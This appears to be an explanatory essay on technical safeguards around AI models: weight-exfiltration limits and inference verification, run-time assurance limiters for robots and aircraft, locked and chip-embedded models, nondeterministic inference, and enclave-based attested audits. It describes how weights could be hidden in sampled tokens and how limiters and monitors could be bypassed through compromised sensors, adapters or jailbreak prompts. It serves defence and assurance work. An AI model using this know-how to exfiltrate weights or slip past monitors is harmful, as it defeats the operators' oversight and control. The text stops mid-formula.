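A company that sells access to a model has to let the model's answers out. A service that writes 100 billion tokens a day, at about four bytes each, would send out about 400 GB a day, or an average of 37 megabits a second. A cap below this would cut customers off, and even a cap at this level would let a terabyte out in two and a half days. Images and video take far more data than text.

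The operator can do better by separating the answers from all other traffic. The answers leave through one gateway that passes only tokens, and everything else gets a much lower limit. A thief who controls the servers that run the model then has to hide the weights in the answers. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, each token can carry at most

log₂ 100,000 ≈ 16.6 bits

or about two bytes. If the thief turned every answer into code, the terabyte would take just under five days, but every customer would be receiving nonsense. A thief whose own accounts receive 1% of the answers could leave the other customers alone and would need about 16 months.

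The thief can also hide data in answers that look normal to a human reader. A language model usually chooses each token partly at random from several that would fit. If two words are equally suitable, choosing the first can stand for 0 and the second for 1. This slows the theft further, but it removes the most obvious sign, which is nonsensical answers.

### Checking that the answers came from the model

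The thief can hide data in the random choice of tokens, so the operator fixes the random numbers in advance. These numbers are part of the input x, so f(θ, x) has one correct answer, which a trusted machine with the same weights can compute and compare with the output. This is like running a request on two GPUs to catch altered weights, but the second machine has less to do. It already has the first machine's whole answer and can check all the tokens at once, whereas the first had to produce them one after another.

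Rounding differences between working GPUs prevent a perfect match, because they can change which token is selected when two are almost tied. The checker has to tolerate these cases, and a thief can still hide data in them.

In *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration*, Rinberg, Karvonen and colleagues (2025) measured how much room this leaves, using open models with 3 billion to 30 billion weights. On the largest, a model from the Qwen family, their detector cut the information a thief could hide to less than 0.5% of the original amount, with a false-alarm rate of 0.01%. This would slow a theft by a factor of more than 200. For the invented service, the five-day theft that uses every answer would take more than two and a half years, and the 16-month theft would take more than 250 years.

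The operator can check just a sample of the answers. Stealing a terabyte at two bytes a token takes about 480 billion tokens, so checking one token in a million would still cover about 480,000 of the thief's tokens. The checker needs an accurate copy of the prompts and answers, and the thief must not control that copy. A gateway on a separate chip is a sensible place to make it, because the server can't alter what the gateway has already recorded.

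The tests used models much smaller than the trillion-weight one in the example, and larger models spread over many GPUs may have more rounding differences. At a false alarm rate of 0.01%, ten million checks a day would produce about 1,000 false alarms, so the operator would have to look for servers with an unusual number of mismatches instead of investigating each one.

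## Robots and aircraft: a simple limiter around an unverified model

A cap on outgoing data works without anyone having to understand the model behind it. Engineers can limit the movements of a robot or aircraft in a similar way. In run-time assurance, a small, thoroughly checked program monitors a complex controller and overrides it when its next action would be dangerous. Hobbs, Mote and colleagues (2021), in *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems*, explain that the complex controller can be a human pilot, a conventional program or a neural network. The simplex architecture is the version that switches completely from the complex controller to a fallback:

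1. The complex controller proposes an action, such as a speed for a robot's arm.
2. The monitor uses sensor readings and equations of motion to predict where the action would lead.
3. If the result is safe, the action goes to the motors unchanged.
4. If not, a simple fallback takes over, for example by braking.

### What the guarantee says

A machine can be within its limits and still be certain to break them. Hobbs and colleagues give the example of a car heading for a wall at 100 miles per hour from two feet away, which hasn't hit anything yet but can't stop in time. They therefore distinguish the states that break no limit from a smaller safe set, S, in which the fallback can keep the machine indefinitely.

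Let s be the machine's state (its position, speed and so on), F(s, u) its state one step after action u, and b(s) the fallback's action. The fallback has to satisfy

if s ∈ S, then F(s, b(s)) ∈ S

The AI model proposes f(θ, x). In this notation, the switching rule in *A Universal Framework for Generalized Run Time Assurance with JAX Automatic Differentiation* (2022) is

u = f(θ, x) if F(s, f(θ, x)) ∈ S, and u = b(s) otherwise

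Suppose the machine starts in S. If the model's action passes the test, the next state is in S. If the action fails, the fallback acts, and the next state is still in S. The same reasoning applies at every later step, so the machine never leaves S. The argument does not depend on θ or x, so it holds even if someone has altered the weights or the model was badly trained.

The guarantee assumes that the sensors measure s correctly, F predicts the real motion, the monitor runs on time and unaltered, and the motors carry out their commands. Hobbs and colleagues warn that it is invalid if the real machine differs significantly from the equations.

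The fallback also determines how much freedom the model has. A weak fallback can keep only a small set of states safe, so the monitor has to intervene early. *Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction from Design-Time Identification* (Jäger, Friedrich and Seyffer, 2026) enlarges the set by giving a mobile robot several fallbacks to choose from. In the paper's tests, the robot stayed safe both when faults were introduced and when a controller trained by imitation was driving.

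For complicated machines, engineers often can't work out S in advance. The monitor can instead simulate the fallback at each step and check that it reaches a known safe condition without breaking a limit. For a wheeled robot, that condition can be standing still. An aircraft can't stop in midair, so its safe condition might be flying in a level circle. Cutting the power isn't a safe fallback for a two-legged robot, which could fall on someone.

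### How far a robot must stay from a person

For a robot working near people, the main limit is distance. *LiDAR-Based Maintenance of a Safe Distance between a Human and a Robot* defines the protective separation distance as the minimum that lets the robot stop before a collision. If the person approaches at speed v_h, the robot moves at v_r, and the robot takes time t_r to react and t_s to stop, the distance is

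D = v_h × (t_r + t_s) + v_r × t_r + ½ × v_r × t_s + margins

The factor of one half appears because the robot slows steadily to zero, so its average speed while braking is half of v_r. The margins allow for the person's reach and for errors in the measured positions of the person and the robot.

In one example, a person walks at 1.6 m/s and a robot has a reaction time of 0.1 seconds. The robot stops in 0.3 seconds from 1.0 m/s, and in 0.6 seconds from 2.0 m/s with the same braking force.

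| Robot's speed | Person's travel | Robot's travel before braking | Robot's travel while braking | Total before margins |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 m/s | 0.64 m | 0.10 m | 0.15 m | 0.89 m |
| 2.0 m/s | 1.12 m | 0.20 m | 0.60 m | 1.92 m |

Doubling the speed more than doubles the distance, because the braking distance quadruples and the person keeps walking for longer.

A limiter can use the same formula in reverse to find the highest safe speed. If the distance to the person is 1.5 m after subtracting the margins, the limit is about 1.6 m/s. The limiter would reduce a 2.0 m/s command from the model to that limit, however the model produced it.

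The result depends on the assumed walking speed. If someone runs at 3 m/s toward the robot moving at 1.0 m/s, the distance needed is 1.45 m, so a limiter set for 0.89 m would brake too late. The formula also guarantees only that the robot will have stopped, so the person can still walk into it.

The limiter also needs the person's location. Marvel and Norcross describe external observer systems built into the robot's work area in *Implementing Speed and Separation Monitoring in Collaborative Robot Workcells*. These systems can be independent of the computer that runs the robot's AI. But *Analysis of Deep-Learning Methods in an ISO/TS 15066–Compliant Human–Robot Safety Framework* uses deep learning to locate people, so the guarantee depends on a second neural network. If that network misses a person kneeling behind a pallet, the limiter will apply the formula correctly and let the robot move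 at full speed. A laser scanner that treats every object as a possible person avoids this problem, but it stops the robot more often.

### Ground-collision avoidance on the F-16

The US Air Force has used run-time assurance on F-16 fighters since 2014. Its Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS) predicts the aircraft's path and compares it with a digital map of the terrain. If a crash is imminent, the system rolls the wings level and pulls up at 5 g.

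In May 2016, a student pilot passed out in a turn at nearly 9 g. Hobbs and colleagues describe how his aircraft fell from over 17,000 feet to below 8,000 in less than ten seconds. Auto GCAS recovered it less than 3,000 feet above the ground.

The Air Force Research Laboratory (AFRL) credited the system with saving 10 aircraft and 11 pilots, most recently in July 2020. An undated Lockheed Martin page, *Auto GCAS*, gives 12 aircraft and 13 pilots, which is probably a later count. Both organisations helped develop the system, so neither is an independent source, but a recovered aircraft with a flight recording is fairly strong evidence of a save.

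Before the system entered service, it made 1,670 automatic recoveries over 103 test flights without a failure, according to the Air Force's Air Combat Command. If the recoveries were independent, a system that failed 0.18% of the time would still complete that many about one time in 20. Hobbs and colleagues give the actual system's reliability as 98%, which presumably measures something broader. They also note that commercial aviation requires the most serious failures to occur less than once in a billion flight hours. No practical number of test flights could show that, so engineers also have to analyse the program itself, which is much easier if it is small.

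The designers ranked the system's requirements as "do no harm", "do not interfere" and "prevent collisions", in that order. One pilot's comment helps explain why preventing collisions came last. The pilot said that a single false recovery would probably make pilots turn the system off. In a 1995 study, the developers had pilots dive toward the ground and pull up when they felt they had to. The developers concluded that a recovery wouldn't be a nuisance if it started with less than 1.5 seconds to spare.

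Some of these choices would be dangerous if an AI model were flying. Auto GCAS doesn't act when a system it relies on has failed, because it might make matters worse and there is a pilot to take over. With a neural network flying, the same failure would leave it unsupervised. A pilot can also turn Auto GCAS off, which a model must not be able to do.

### Limits on the X-62A

The X-62A is an F-16 modified for testing autonomous flight. Singletary, Cohen and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Guardrails in the Sky*, tested a form of run-time assurance on it that blends the pilot's commands with the fallback's instead of switching between them:

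u = (1 − λ) × pilot's command + λ × fallback's command, with λ = e^(−βh)

Here h measures the margin that would remain if the aircraft immediately began the fallback, a level 180-degree turn. The parameter β sets how sharply control shifts to the fallback as h falls. If β is 1, the fallback has 5% of the control at h = 3, 37% at h = 1 and all of it at h = 0, the edge of the safe set. Singletary and colleagues prove that, under their equations of motion, this blend keeps the aircraft in the safe set.

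In September 2024, a pilot flew 14 test scenarios over five flights, trying to break limits on height, g-force and position. The aircraft stayed between its height limits of 18,700 and 22,700 feet and didn't cross the virtual fence. When the pilot pushed against the height limits, the aircraft bobbed as control passed back and forth.

The g-force exceeded its limits by a fraction of a g, although every command the system issued was within them. The paper's summary that the system enforced its constraints in all tests is therefore a little too strong. The limits were exceeded because the equations treated the aircraft's response to commands as a simple delay, when the real response was more complicated. Slightly tighter limits on the commands would have fixed this. The paper's first author heads 3Laws, which develops this kind of safety technology for robots.

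The pilot in these tests was human. The proof also applies to an AI pilot, but the flights tested only the attacks this pilot tried, and a neural network might put the aircraft in situations where the equations are less accurate. *Collision Avoidance and Geofencing for Fixed-wing Aircraft with Control Barrier Functions* (2024) tested a neural network under a related filter, but only in a simulation of the X-62A. *Systems Theoretic Process Analysis of a Run Time Assured Neural Network Control* (2022) set out safety requirements for a hypothetical flight in a real aircraft. It included a human safety pilot ready to take over and tests of the filter with scripted controllers, which can be programmed to give unsafe commands at chosen moments.

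### What the standards ask for

ASTM's *Standard Practice for Methods to Safely Bound Behavior of Aircraft Systems* (2021), known as F3269, covers run-time assurance mainly for uncrewed aircraft. It divides the protective system into an input manager, a safety monitor, a switch and a recovery function. Each must meet the assurance level set by the aircraft's safety assessment. The complex controller doesn't have to meet aviation's usual software standards. It can be a neural network or a bought-in product whose source code is unavailable, and the maker can update it after certification with less rework.

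F3269 excludes the integration of hardware and software, which developers have to consider separately, so it doesn't settle whether the monitor can share a processor and memory with the AI it monitors. If it does, a fault like the one in phone accelerators could let the AI's software overwrite the monitor.

The international standards bodies ISO and IEC cover the subject more broadly in TR 5469, which India republished unchanged as the Bureau of Indian Standards' *Artificial Intelligence — Functional Safety and AI Systems* (2024). This technical report gives advice but sets no requirements. It describes a non-AI fallback, a supervisor that enforces limits, and several AI models that vote. The monitor may also use AI, but designers must then consider how independent it is of the main system. The report also warns that crude limits can restrict a model so much that the machine behaves like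 its limiter and loses the benefit of the model.

ISO and IEC are working on a successor, TS 22440, that will contain requirements. The German standards body DIN still lists the first part as a project on its page *Artificial intelligence*. The comment period for the third part, on examples, closed in April 2026, according to ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems*. The British standards body BSI says the series will discuss in general terms how security threats can affect an AI system's safety.

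The rules on separation distance for factory robots are now in ISO 10218-2, according to IBF Solutions. The companion standard on the robots themselves, ISO's *Robotics* (2025), excludes consumer products and service robots that the public can access. A humanoid home robot that walks around among children may therefore come with less protection than a factory arm that is bolted down.

### The Unitree flaws

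Unitree is a Chinese company that makes four-legged and humanoid robots. *Cybersecurity of Teleoperated Quadruped Robots* (2026) reviews several flaws that researchers disclosed in its products in 2025. One, CVE-2025-35027, let attackers run commands over Bluetooth on several models, including the Go2 and the humanoid G1. The robots' Bluetooth set-up also relied on an encryption key built into their software. Another flaw, CVE-2025-2894, left the older Go1 open to remote surveillance without a login. The survey also cites a finding that the G1 regularly sent joint data, battery data and recorded sound to distant servers.

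These flaws matter for run-time assurance because an intruder who can run commands may be able to change the limiter as well as the AI, depending on where the limiter runs. *The Cybersecurity of a Humanoid Robot* (2025) describes two computers inside the G1 and a master service that manages the robot's other services. It shows obstacle avoidance, path planning and speech recognition among the internal components.

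This suggests that obstacle avoidance was ordinary software, managed like everything else, but it doesn't prove that an intruder could turn it off, because the second computer or the motor controllers might enforce their own limits. Unitree could have used the two computers to separate the limiter from the networked software, but the published architecture isn't evidence that it did. The G1's obstacle avoidance should not count as an independent limiter until a test shows that someone who takes over the networked software can't exceed the limits.

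Putting the limiter on its own chip isn't enough if it gets its information from the compromised computer. Suppose a robot is moving at 2.0 m/s and a person is 1 m away. If the intruder reports the distance as 3 m, the limiter will compare 3 m with the required distance of 1.92 m and let the robot continue. The limiter needs its own sensor, or at least a sensor connection that the compromised computer can't alter. It also has to be the last device before the motors, and an intruder must not be able to change its settings over the robot's Bluetooth or internet connection.

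Secure boot and signed updates suit such a limiter well. Its program can be short enough for engineers to test thoroughly or prove correct, so evidence that the approved version is running is also evidence about how the robot will move.

### Harms without a safe set

A limiter of this kind needs a state it can measure, a boundary between safe and unsafe states, a way to predict the effect of an action, and a fallback that is safe whenever it takes over. For many harms, at least one of these is missing.

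| Possible harm | What the monitor would have to know | Possible fallback |
|---|---|---|
| The arm hits its owner | Distance and speed | Stop |
| It brings the wrong tablets | What the tablets are and what she should take | Bring nothing, which may also be harmful |
| It tells her that her chest pain can wait | Her medical condition and what she will do after hearing the answer | Tell her to call a doctor |
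| It falsely says that it has locked the door | Whether the door is locked | Report the lock's own sensor |
| It persuades her to distrust her daughter | Whether the claims are true, and their effect on her | None that is clearly safe |

A robot's advice has no safety limit equivalent to a stopping distance. Whether "rest and see how you feel" is safe depends on facts about the owner that the robot may not have. That advice can be right for a strained muscle but fatal for a heart attack. TR 5469 lists the lack of a specification in advance among the problems in verifying AI systems, and a monitor can only enforce a boundary that someone has specified.

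Silence isn't always a safe fallback either. If the owner has collapsed and a visitor asks how to give chest compressions, she could die if the robot refuses to answer. A fixed reply, such as telling anyone who mentions chest pain to call an ambulance, protects against one bad answer but causes some false alarms. It also doesn't help someone who describes the pain as indigestion.

Deception is harder still, because a lie and a true statement can have the same form. For a single fact, such as whether the door is locked, a separate sensor can check what the robot says. To check everything it says, the monitor would need roughly the same knowledge and language ability as the model. It would be another complex, unverified model, and the proof for the simple limiter would no longer apply.

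A limit on movement also doesn't prevent some physical harms. The robot could put a pan of oil on a hot stove and leave the room without coming too close to anyone. A temperature cut-off on the stove would be a better safeguard, and it would work whichever model was running the robot.

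## Models that cannot be changed: locked medical software and a model built into a chip

A limiter's guarantee holds whatever the model does, so the model can change. Makers of medical software have usually frozen the model instead. In 2019, the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) described a locked algorithm as one that gives the same result each time it receives the same input and doesn't change with use. Software that keeps learning from its patients isn't locked, because what it learns can change the result for the same scan.

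An early example is IDx-DR, which the FDA authorised in April 2018. It examines retinal photographs for damage from diabetes and refers patients to a specialist without a doctor first interpreting the image. The developers locked the software and then tested it on 900 people with diabetes at ten primary care sites. According to the FDA's announcement, the software was right for about 87% of patients with more than mild disease and about 90% of the others. A clinic can rely on those figures only if it's running the version that the developers tested.

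### Changes agreed in advance

Locking also blocks improvements. If the developers found a way to raise the 87% to 92%, applying it would change an authorised device, and a significant change normally needs a new authorisation.

Under FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025), a maker can submit a plan for future changes along with its application to sell a device. The plan describes the changes the maker intends to make, how it will develop, test and install them, and what effects they could have. If the FDA accepts the plan, the maker can make those changes without a new submission for each. The guidance covers all the main routes to market, including 510(k) clearance for devices similar to existing ones and premarket approval for the riskiest.

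The current version of the FDA's guidance on predetermined change control plans (PCCPs) dates from August 2025. The FDA published a draft in April 2023 and a final text on 4 December 2024, according to King & Spalding's *FDA Publishes Final Predetermined Change Control Plan Guidance* (2024). Baumhardt's *Small Change* (2025) found that the December text differed little from the draft, except that it covered AI in general instead of only machine learning. Yoo's *FDA Final Guidance on PCCP* (2025) calls the December text "initial guidance", but it was already final.

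A plan for a retina scanner like IDx-DR might contain the following invented entries.

| Part of the plan | Entry |
|---|---|
| Planned change | Retrain the model to accept photographs from a second make of camera |
| Method | Test each camera on 400 patients with the disease and 1,000 without it, none of them used in training. Release the new version only if it finds at least 85% of the disease and clears at least 87% of the other patients |
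| Possible effects | Results from the first camera could get worse, so a failure on either camera stops the release |

If the retrained model detects only 84% of cases, the maker can't release it under this plan. A version that also looks for glaucoma would need a new submission, because the plan doesn't mention glaucoma. The plan should also account for chance, because a measured rate of 87% in 400 patients is compatible with a true rate of about 84% to 90%. A model whose true rate is slightly below the required 85% could therefore pass.

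A device with such a plan runs one fixed model after another. Secure boot can confirm that the maker signed the latest model, but not that it passed the tests in the plan.

### A language model wired into a chip

A maker can unlock its own software by issuing a signed update. Taalas, a company in Toronto, has built a chip called the HC1 whose model nobody can update, because the weights of Llama 3.1 8B, a small language model from Meta, are wired into it. Bajic, the company's chief executive, announced the chip in February 2026 in *The path to ubiquitous AI*.

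The Next Platform's *Taalas Etches AI Models Onto Transistors To Rocket Boost Inference* (2026) describes the design from an interview with the company. The weights are in mask ROM, memory whose contents the factory sets when it lays down the chip's wiring. Bajic says that a single transistor can store a weight and multiply by it, but he keeps the method secret. The HC1 avoids the repeated fetching of weights from memory that a GPU requires.

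Taalas tested its HC1 chip in its own laboratory and measured more than 17,000 tokens a second for one user, with inputs and outputs of about 1,000 tokens each. At that speed, the chip writes a 1,000-token answer in about 0.06 seconds. Bajic says this speed is nearly ten times the previous best. Taalas calls the chip a "technology demonstrator".

A new model requires a new chip. Taalas changes two layers of metal in the design and says it can go from weights to working cards in two months. But the chip has some rewritable memory (SRAM), so much of what affects its answers can still change.

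| Part | Can it change after manufacture? |
|---|---|
| The model's main weights | No |
| Adapters, small sets of extra weights | Yes |
| Size of the context window, the amount of text the model can take into account | Yes |
| The operator's instructions and the user's text | Yes, with every request |
| Software on the server that holds the cards | Yes |

Bajic's announcement confirms the entries on the main weights, the adapters and the context window. It doesn't mention the operator's instructions, but a language model reads these as ordinary text, so they can't be part of the wiring.

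Adapters matter most for integrity. The kind that the HC1 supports, called LoRA, leaves a table of weights W alone and adds a correction:

output = Wx + B(Ax)

Here x stands for the numbers entering that part of the model. If W has 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns, it contains about 16.8 million weights. A typical adapter might use an A with 16 rows and a B with 16 columns, together containing about 131,000 numbers, less than 1% as many. These can still change the model's behaviour considerably, so companies use them to adapt models to new tasks. Even if the depot gate's weights were fixed in silicon, an adapter that subtracted 4 from the third one would let in the plain car. An assurance claim about an HC1 therefore has to cover both the adapter and the chip.

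The wired-in weights also differ from the ones Meta published, because Taalas rounded them to a mix of 3-bit and 6-bit numbers to fit them on the chip. Three bits can represent only eight different values. Bajic concedes that the rounding makes the model somewhat worse than it is on a GPU. Safety tests of Meta's original are therefore only indirect evidence about the HC1, and someone needs to repeat them on the chip.

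The design may spread, because AMD (2026) agreed in August to buy Taalas. It had completed the purchase by November, for up to $2.9 billion, according to *AMD купила разработчика ИИ-чипов Taalas* (2026). AMD intends to use the technology alongside its own GPUs but hasn't said in which products or when. The Next Platform reports that Taalas expected its next generation to hold 20 billion weights per chip, so a model with trillions of weights would need a few tens of chips.

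### Same weights, different answers

People may take "locked" to mean that a model's weights never change, that the same input always gets the same output, or that the output is acceptable. Unchanged weights and consistent answers don't make the output acceptable. The gate model had both, and it still let in the car with the trailer. With a language model on a shared server, unchanged weights don't guarantee consistent answers either.

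The reason is rounding. Computers store most of a model's numbers to a limited precision, so the order in which they add them can affect the total. Suppose a machine keeps only three significant digits and has to add 1,000, 4 and 4. If it starts with 1,000 + 4, it gets 1,004, which it rounds to 1,000. Adding the other 4 gives 1,000 again. If it adds the two fours first, it gets 8, and 1,008 rounds to 1,010.

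A GPU does thousands of calculations at once. *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, published by the AI company Thinking Machines in September 2025, argues that when a language model answers a question, the order of these calculations doesn't vary with which ones happen to finish first, as engineers often assume it does. Multiplying the same two tables of numbers 1,000 times on a GPU gives exactly the same result every time.

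The company traces most of the variation to batching. A server processes several users' requests together, and its software divides the additions according to the number of requests in the batch. Each of the GPU's cores can do a whole sum when there are many requests, but when there are few, the software may split each sum between cores to keep them all busy and then combine the parts. This changes the order of the additions and therefore the rounding, so a user's answer can depend on how busy the server was. In the notation f(θ, x), the other users' requests become part of x, although the user can't see or control them.

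These differences matter mainly when two possible next tokens are almost equally likely. The model generates each token based on the ones before it, so one changed token can change the rest of the answer.

Thinking Machines tested this on Qwen3-235B, a large open model. It sent the request "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times and collected 1,000 tokens each time. The model always picked the highest-scoring token, so there was no deliberate randomness. The test produced 80 different answers, and the most common one appeared 78 times. All 1,000 answers were identical for the first 102 tokens. From the 103rd, 992 gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and eight gave it as "New York City".

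Both birthplaces are correct, so outputs can differ and all be acceptable. But if a harmful sentence appeared as rarely as "New York City" did, in 0.8% of runs, a tester who tried the prompt 50 times would have about a two-thirds chance of never seeing it.

The company then rewrote the parts of the software that add up long lists of numbers, so that the order of addition no longer depended on the batch. One of these parts, attention, combines information from the earlier tokens. Ordinary software might split 1,000 earlier tokens into four pieces of 250 to divide them among four cores, and might use a different number of pieces when the server is busier. The new version always uses pieces of 256, with a shorter one at the end, so the splits stay in the same places. With these changes, all 1,000 answers were identical.

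The new software was slower. On a smaller model, 1,000 requests took 26 seconds with the ordinary software, 55 seconds with the first version of the new software and 42 seconds with an improved version. Thinking Machines had put little effort into making the new software faster.

LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) reports a similar result from another team, using different serving software. In tests of 50 trials each, the ordinary mode produced up to 18 different outputs, while the deterministic mode produced only one output in each test. The ordinary mode produced only one output in a few tests, so a short test that finds no variation is weak evidence that there is none.

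The guarantee also depends on the hardware and software. Thinking Machines notes that a different GPU or software version may round differently, even if each gives consistent results on its own. An operator who replaces its H100s with B200s could therefore change some answers without changing the weights. To meet the FDA's 2019 description, a maker has to fix the program f and the hardware as well as θ. This is fairly easy for a retina scanner that examines one photograph at a time on one machine, but much harder for a language model that thousands of people share.

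According to The Next Platform, the HC1 can answer requests quickly without batching them, so it may avoid the main cause of variation in outputs. But Taalas hasn't published a test of whether the same input always gets the same output, and an operator could still choose to add randomness.

A locked model is guaranteed to give the same output only when the input is identical. A second photograph of the same eye has slightly different pixels, so the scanner can give the patient a different result even though its model has not changed.

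### Protection from tampering and silent updates

Wiring the weights into a chip prevents attacks that change weights after a machine has checked them. Rowhammer attacks DRAM, but the HC1 doesn't keep its main weights there. An intruder who took over the server's network card, as in Eclypsium's demonstration, couldn't rewrite them either. The intruder might still alter the user's question on its way to the chip, change the answer on its way back, or load a different adapter.

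The chip also prevents silent updates to the model's main weights. A company that offers a model over the internet can replace it overnight, and customers may notice only when the answers change. The owner of an HC1 card knows that the main weights are the ones it tested last year, so those tests remain relevant as long as the adapter, instructions and surrounding software are also the same. A customer who uses the chip over the internet needs separate evidence that the tested model is producing the answers, because the company could send the requests to an ordinary GPU instead.

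Nobody can correct the weights after manufacture, so if someone alters the file before Taalas makes the chips, every chip made from it will keep the altered weights. A buyer could check for this by comparing the chip's outputs with those of a trusted software copy of the rounded model on the same inputs. That would catch widespread damage, but probably not a change that affects one rare topic.

### Faults that stay and patients who change

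Read-only boot code in a phone can be a good choice if the code is short enough that a serious fault is unlikely. The same reasoning doesn't apply to a language model, because someone will almost certainly find a prompt that gets harmful answers from it. If the model is built into a chip, that prompt would keep working on every copy. If the chip also gives identical output for identical input, the prompt would work every time, as long as the operator's settings stayed the same.

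Taalas would need about two months to produce a corrected chip, and the operator would then have to replace the cards. In the meantime, the operator could block the known prompt, though an attacker might get around the block just by rewording it. An adapter could probably correct some of the behaviour sooner, but an attacker could also use one to tamper with the chip, so the operator should accept only signed adapters.

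A frozen model also gets out of date. Llama 3.1's training data ends in December 2023, so the HC1 was already more than two years behind when Taalas announced it. An operator can add newer facts to the model's input, but the model won't detect when they are needed.

Medical software can become less useful even when its accuracy stays the same. Suppose a clinic's retina scanner detects retinal disease in 87% of the patients who have it and correctly clears 90% of those who don't. At first, a quarter of the clinic's patients have the disease. Then the clinic starts screening people soon after their diabetes diagnosis, and the share drops to a tenth.

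| Per 1,000 patients | A quarter have the disease | A tenth have the disease |
|---|---|---|
| Correct referrals | 218 | 87 |
| Unnecessary referrals | 75 | 90 |
| Share of referrals that are correct | 74% | 49% |

The software, its weights and both accuracy rates are the same in each column, and every integrity check would pass. But about half the patients it now sends to a specialist don't need to go. In practice, the accuracy rates may change too, for example if the new patients are younger or the clinic buys another camera.

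In April 2020, the University of Michigan's hospital switched off a widely sold program that warned staff of sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection, because the program was raising false alarms. Finlayson and colleagues, writing in the *New England Journal of Medicine* in 2021, attributed the false alarms to changes in the hospital's patients during the Covid-19 pandemic. One hospital in a pandemic is an extreme case and doesn't show how quickly such programs get worse in ordinary years.

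A hospital can notice a slower decline only by comparing the program's results with what doctors later find in the same patients. For the retina scanner, this means following up some of the patients it cleared, since a specialist would otherwise see only the ones it referred. A maker whose change control plan covers retraining on data from recent patients can use these findings to correct the model without a new submission.

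## Attested audits: tying test results to the model in use

A clinic with a locked retina scanner has to take the maker's word that its version is the one that passed the trial. Users of an online language model are in a weaker position, because the company can replace the model at any time and outside auditors rarely get the weights. *Attestable Audits* (Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues, 2025) proposes running the tests inside a trusted execution environment, or enclave, that neither the provider nor the auditor controls. Both can send it encrypted files, which is meant to keep the auditor from copying the weights and the provider from seeing the test questions and training the model on them.

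### From the test to the user's answer

1. The enclave starts from a known software image, creates a key pair and attests to both. The provider and the auditor check this attestation before sending anything.
2. The provider encrypts the model for the enclave. The auditor does the same with the test questions and the code that runs and marks them.
3. The enclave runs the tests in a sandbox, so that malicious code in the model or the tests can't interfere with the record. It produces a single overall score.
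4. The enclave makes one hash of the model and another of the test code and questions together. It publishes a signed record in a public log, tying both hashes to the score.
5. A second enclave answers users' requests. It downloads the record, hashes the model that the provider loads, and stops if the hash is different.
6. With each answer, the user receives a signed statement that links the model's hash, the prompt, the answer and the score.

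The paper's pseudocode for step 4 signs only the two hashes. A real implementation would have to sign the score too, because otherwise someone could publish a different score next to a genuine signature.

The signed statements could later serve as evidence. A user could show a regulator a harmful answer and prove that it came from a model with a good score. Schnabl and colleagues also suggest that the operator of a self-driving car could prove in court that the car was running an audited model when it had an accident. The hash check in step 5 also catches honest mistakes, such as installing the wrong version.

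Trusted Computing Group suggests that all of a vendor's cloud customers could rely on one vetted audit, which would spread the cost. The signed record would let each customer check that the audit covers the model they are using. However, the test questions have to stay secret, so customers can't judge for themselves whether the tests were good. In this design, a regulator and the auditor agree on the tests.

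An optional preparation step weakens the link between the audit and the model in use. The enclave can round the weights to make a smaller copy and sign a record that the copy came from the full model. The provider can then have the copy audited but serve the full model to users. As with the rounded weights in Taalas's chip, the copy's score is only indirect evidence about the full model.

### The prototype and its cost

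Schnabl and colleagues built a prototype on Amazon's Nitro Enclaves. It ran Llama 3.1 8B, the model that Taalas wired into its chip, with the weights rounded to four bits. They used 500 prompts from each of three public test sets: MMLU (multiple-choice exam questions), XSum (documents to summarise) and ToxicChat (messages to a chatbot, including some attempts to get around its safeguards).

| | Enclave, 4 processor cores | 4 processor cores, no enclave | GPU, no enclave, 16-bit weights |
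|---|---|---|---|
| Tokens per second | 1.84 | 2.04 | 202 |
| Cost per 100,000 tokens | $5.80 | $2.61 | $0.12 |
| Correct multiple-choice answers | 51.4% | 52.6% | 58.9% |
| Toxic replies | 2.4% | 2.0% | 2.6% |

The paper puts the enclave's cost at 2.2 times that of an ordinary processor and 21.7 times that of a GPU. The first figure matches the table, but the second compares the GPU with a processor that isn't running an enclave, so the enclave costs about 48 times as much as the GPU.

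Most of this overhead comes from running the language model on a CPU instead of a GPU. The researchers expected the overhead on confidential GPUs to be as low as five times. That estimate now looks pessimistic, since Asad and Grunseid measured slowdowns of about 1% to 39% when models were answering requests on B200 GPUs.

Everyone involved has to trust the enclave's maker, in this case Amazon. The parties could repeat the audit on several makers' enclaves, so each user can choose which result to trust. But then a flaw in any one enclave could expose the weights and the test questions.

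### Apple's Private Cloud Compute

Apple already uses a similar check on the servers for Private Cloud Compute, its service for AI requests that are too demanding for an iPhone. According to Apple's *Private Cloud Compute*, the company records measurements of all the code on these servers in a public log, and it can't remove an entry without outsiders noticing. Before sending a request, the phone checks the servers' attestations and encrypts the request only for servers whose measurements match the log, so a server with unlisted software can't read it.

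Apple also promises to publish each software image within 90 days of listing it. A phone may therefore accept software that outsiders haven't yet been able to inspect.

Researchers can use the images to check Apple's claims about data handling. The servers have no remote login for administrators and no general-purpose logging, and they are meant to delete a user's data after replying. An independent company relays the requests and hides each phone's network address, which makes it harder for someone who controls one server to direct a particular person's requests to it.

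The security company Trail of Bits, in *PCC* (2024), objected that attestation gives users of Apple's service only limited guarantees, because Apple effectively owns the attestation keys. That has probably changed for part of the service, where other companies now make the hardware. MacRumors' *Apple's Private AI Will Run on Google's Servers* (2026) reports that Apple is extending the service to Google's data centres, using NVIDIA's confidential GPUs and Intel processors with TDX. Apple still approves the software and keeps a ledger of every Google machine in the service, so a key stolen from a chip elsewhere should be useless. Some of the protections were still missing when Apple announced the extension in June 2026, and it planned to add them during beta testing.

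Apple's core requirements for the service cover privacy, access and outside inspection, but not the quality of the answers. The servers protect the model's files from tampering in the same way as their code, which provides some evidence that a phone is using the model Apple intended. But Apple can change the model. Business Standard's *Apple AI now runs on Google, Nvidia tech* reports that Apple's newest models are based on Google's Gemini. Apple said that its requirements "remain exactly the same", but they can stay the same even if the new models answer every question differently.

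Outside researchers can also run the server software on a Mac, but Apple's *Security research on Private Cloud Compute* mentions only demonstration models for this. These models are enough to examine how the software handles data, but they provide little evidence about the answers users get. If Apple added an attested audit to the service, phones could refuse any model without a satisfactory score.

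### What 10,000 successful tests establish

Suppose an auditor draws 10,000 prompts at random from real use, tests each one independently, and finds no failures. If the model's true failure rate is p, the chance of this result is

(1 − p)¹⁰'⁰⁰⁰

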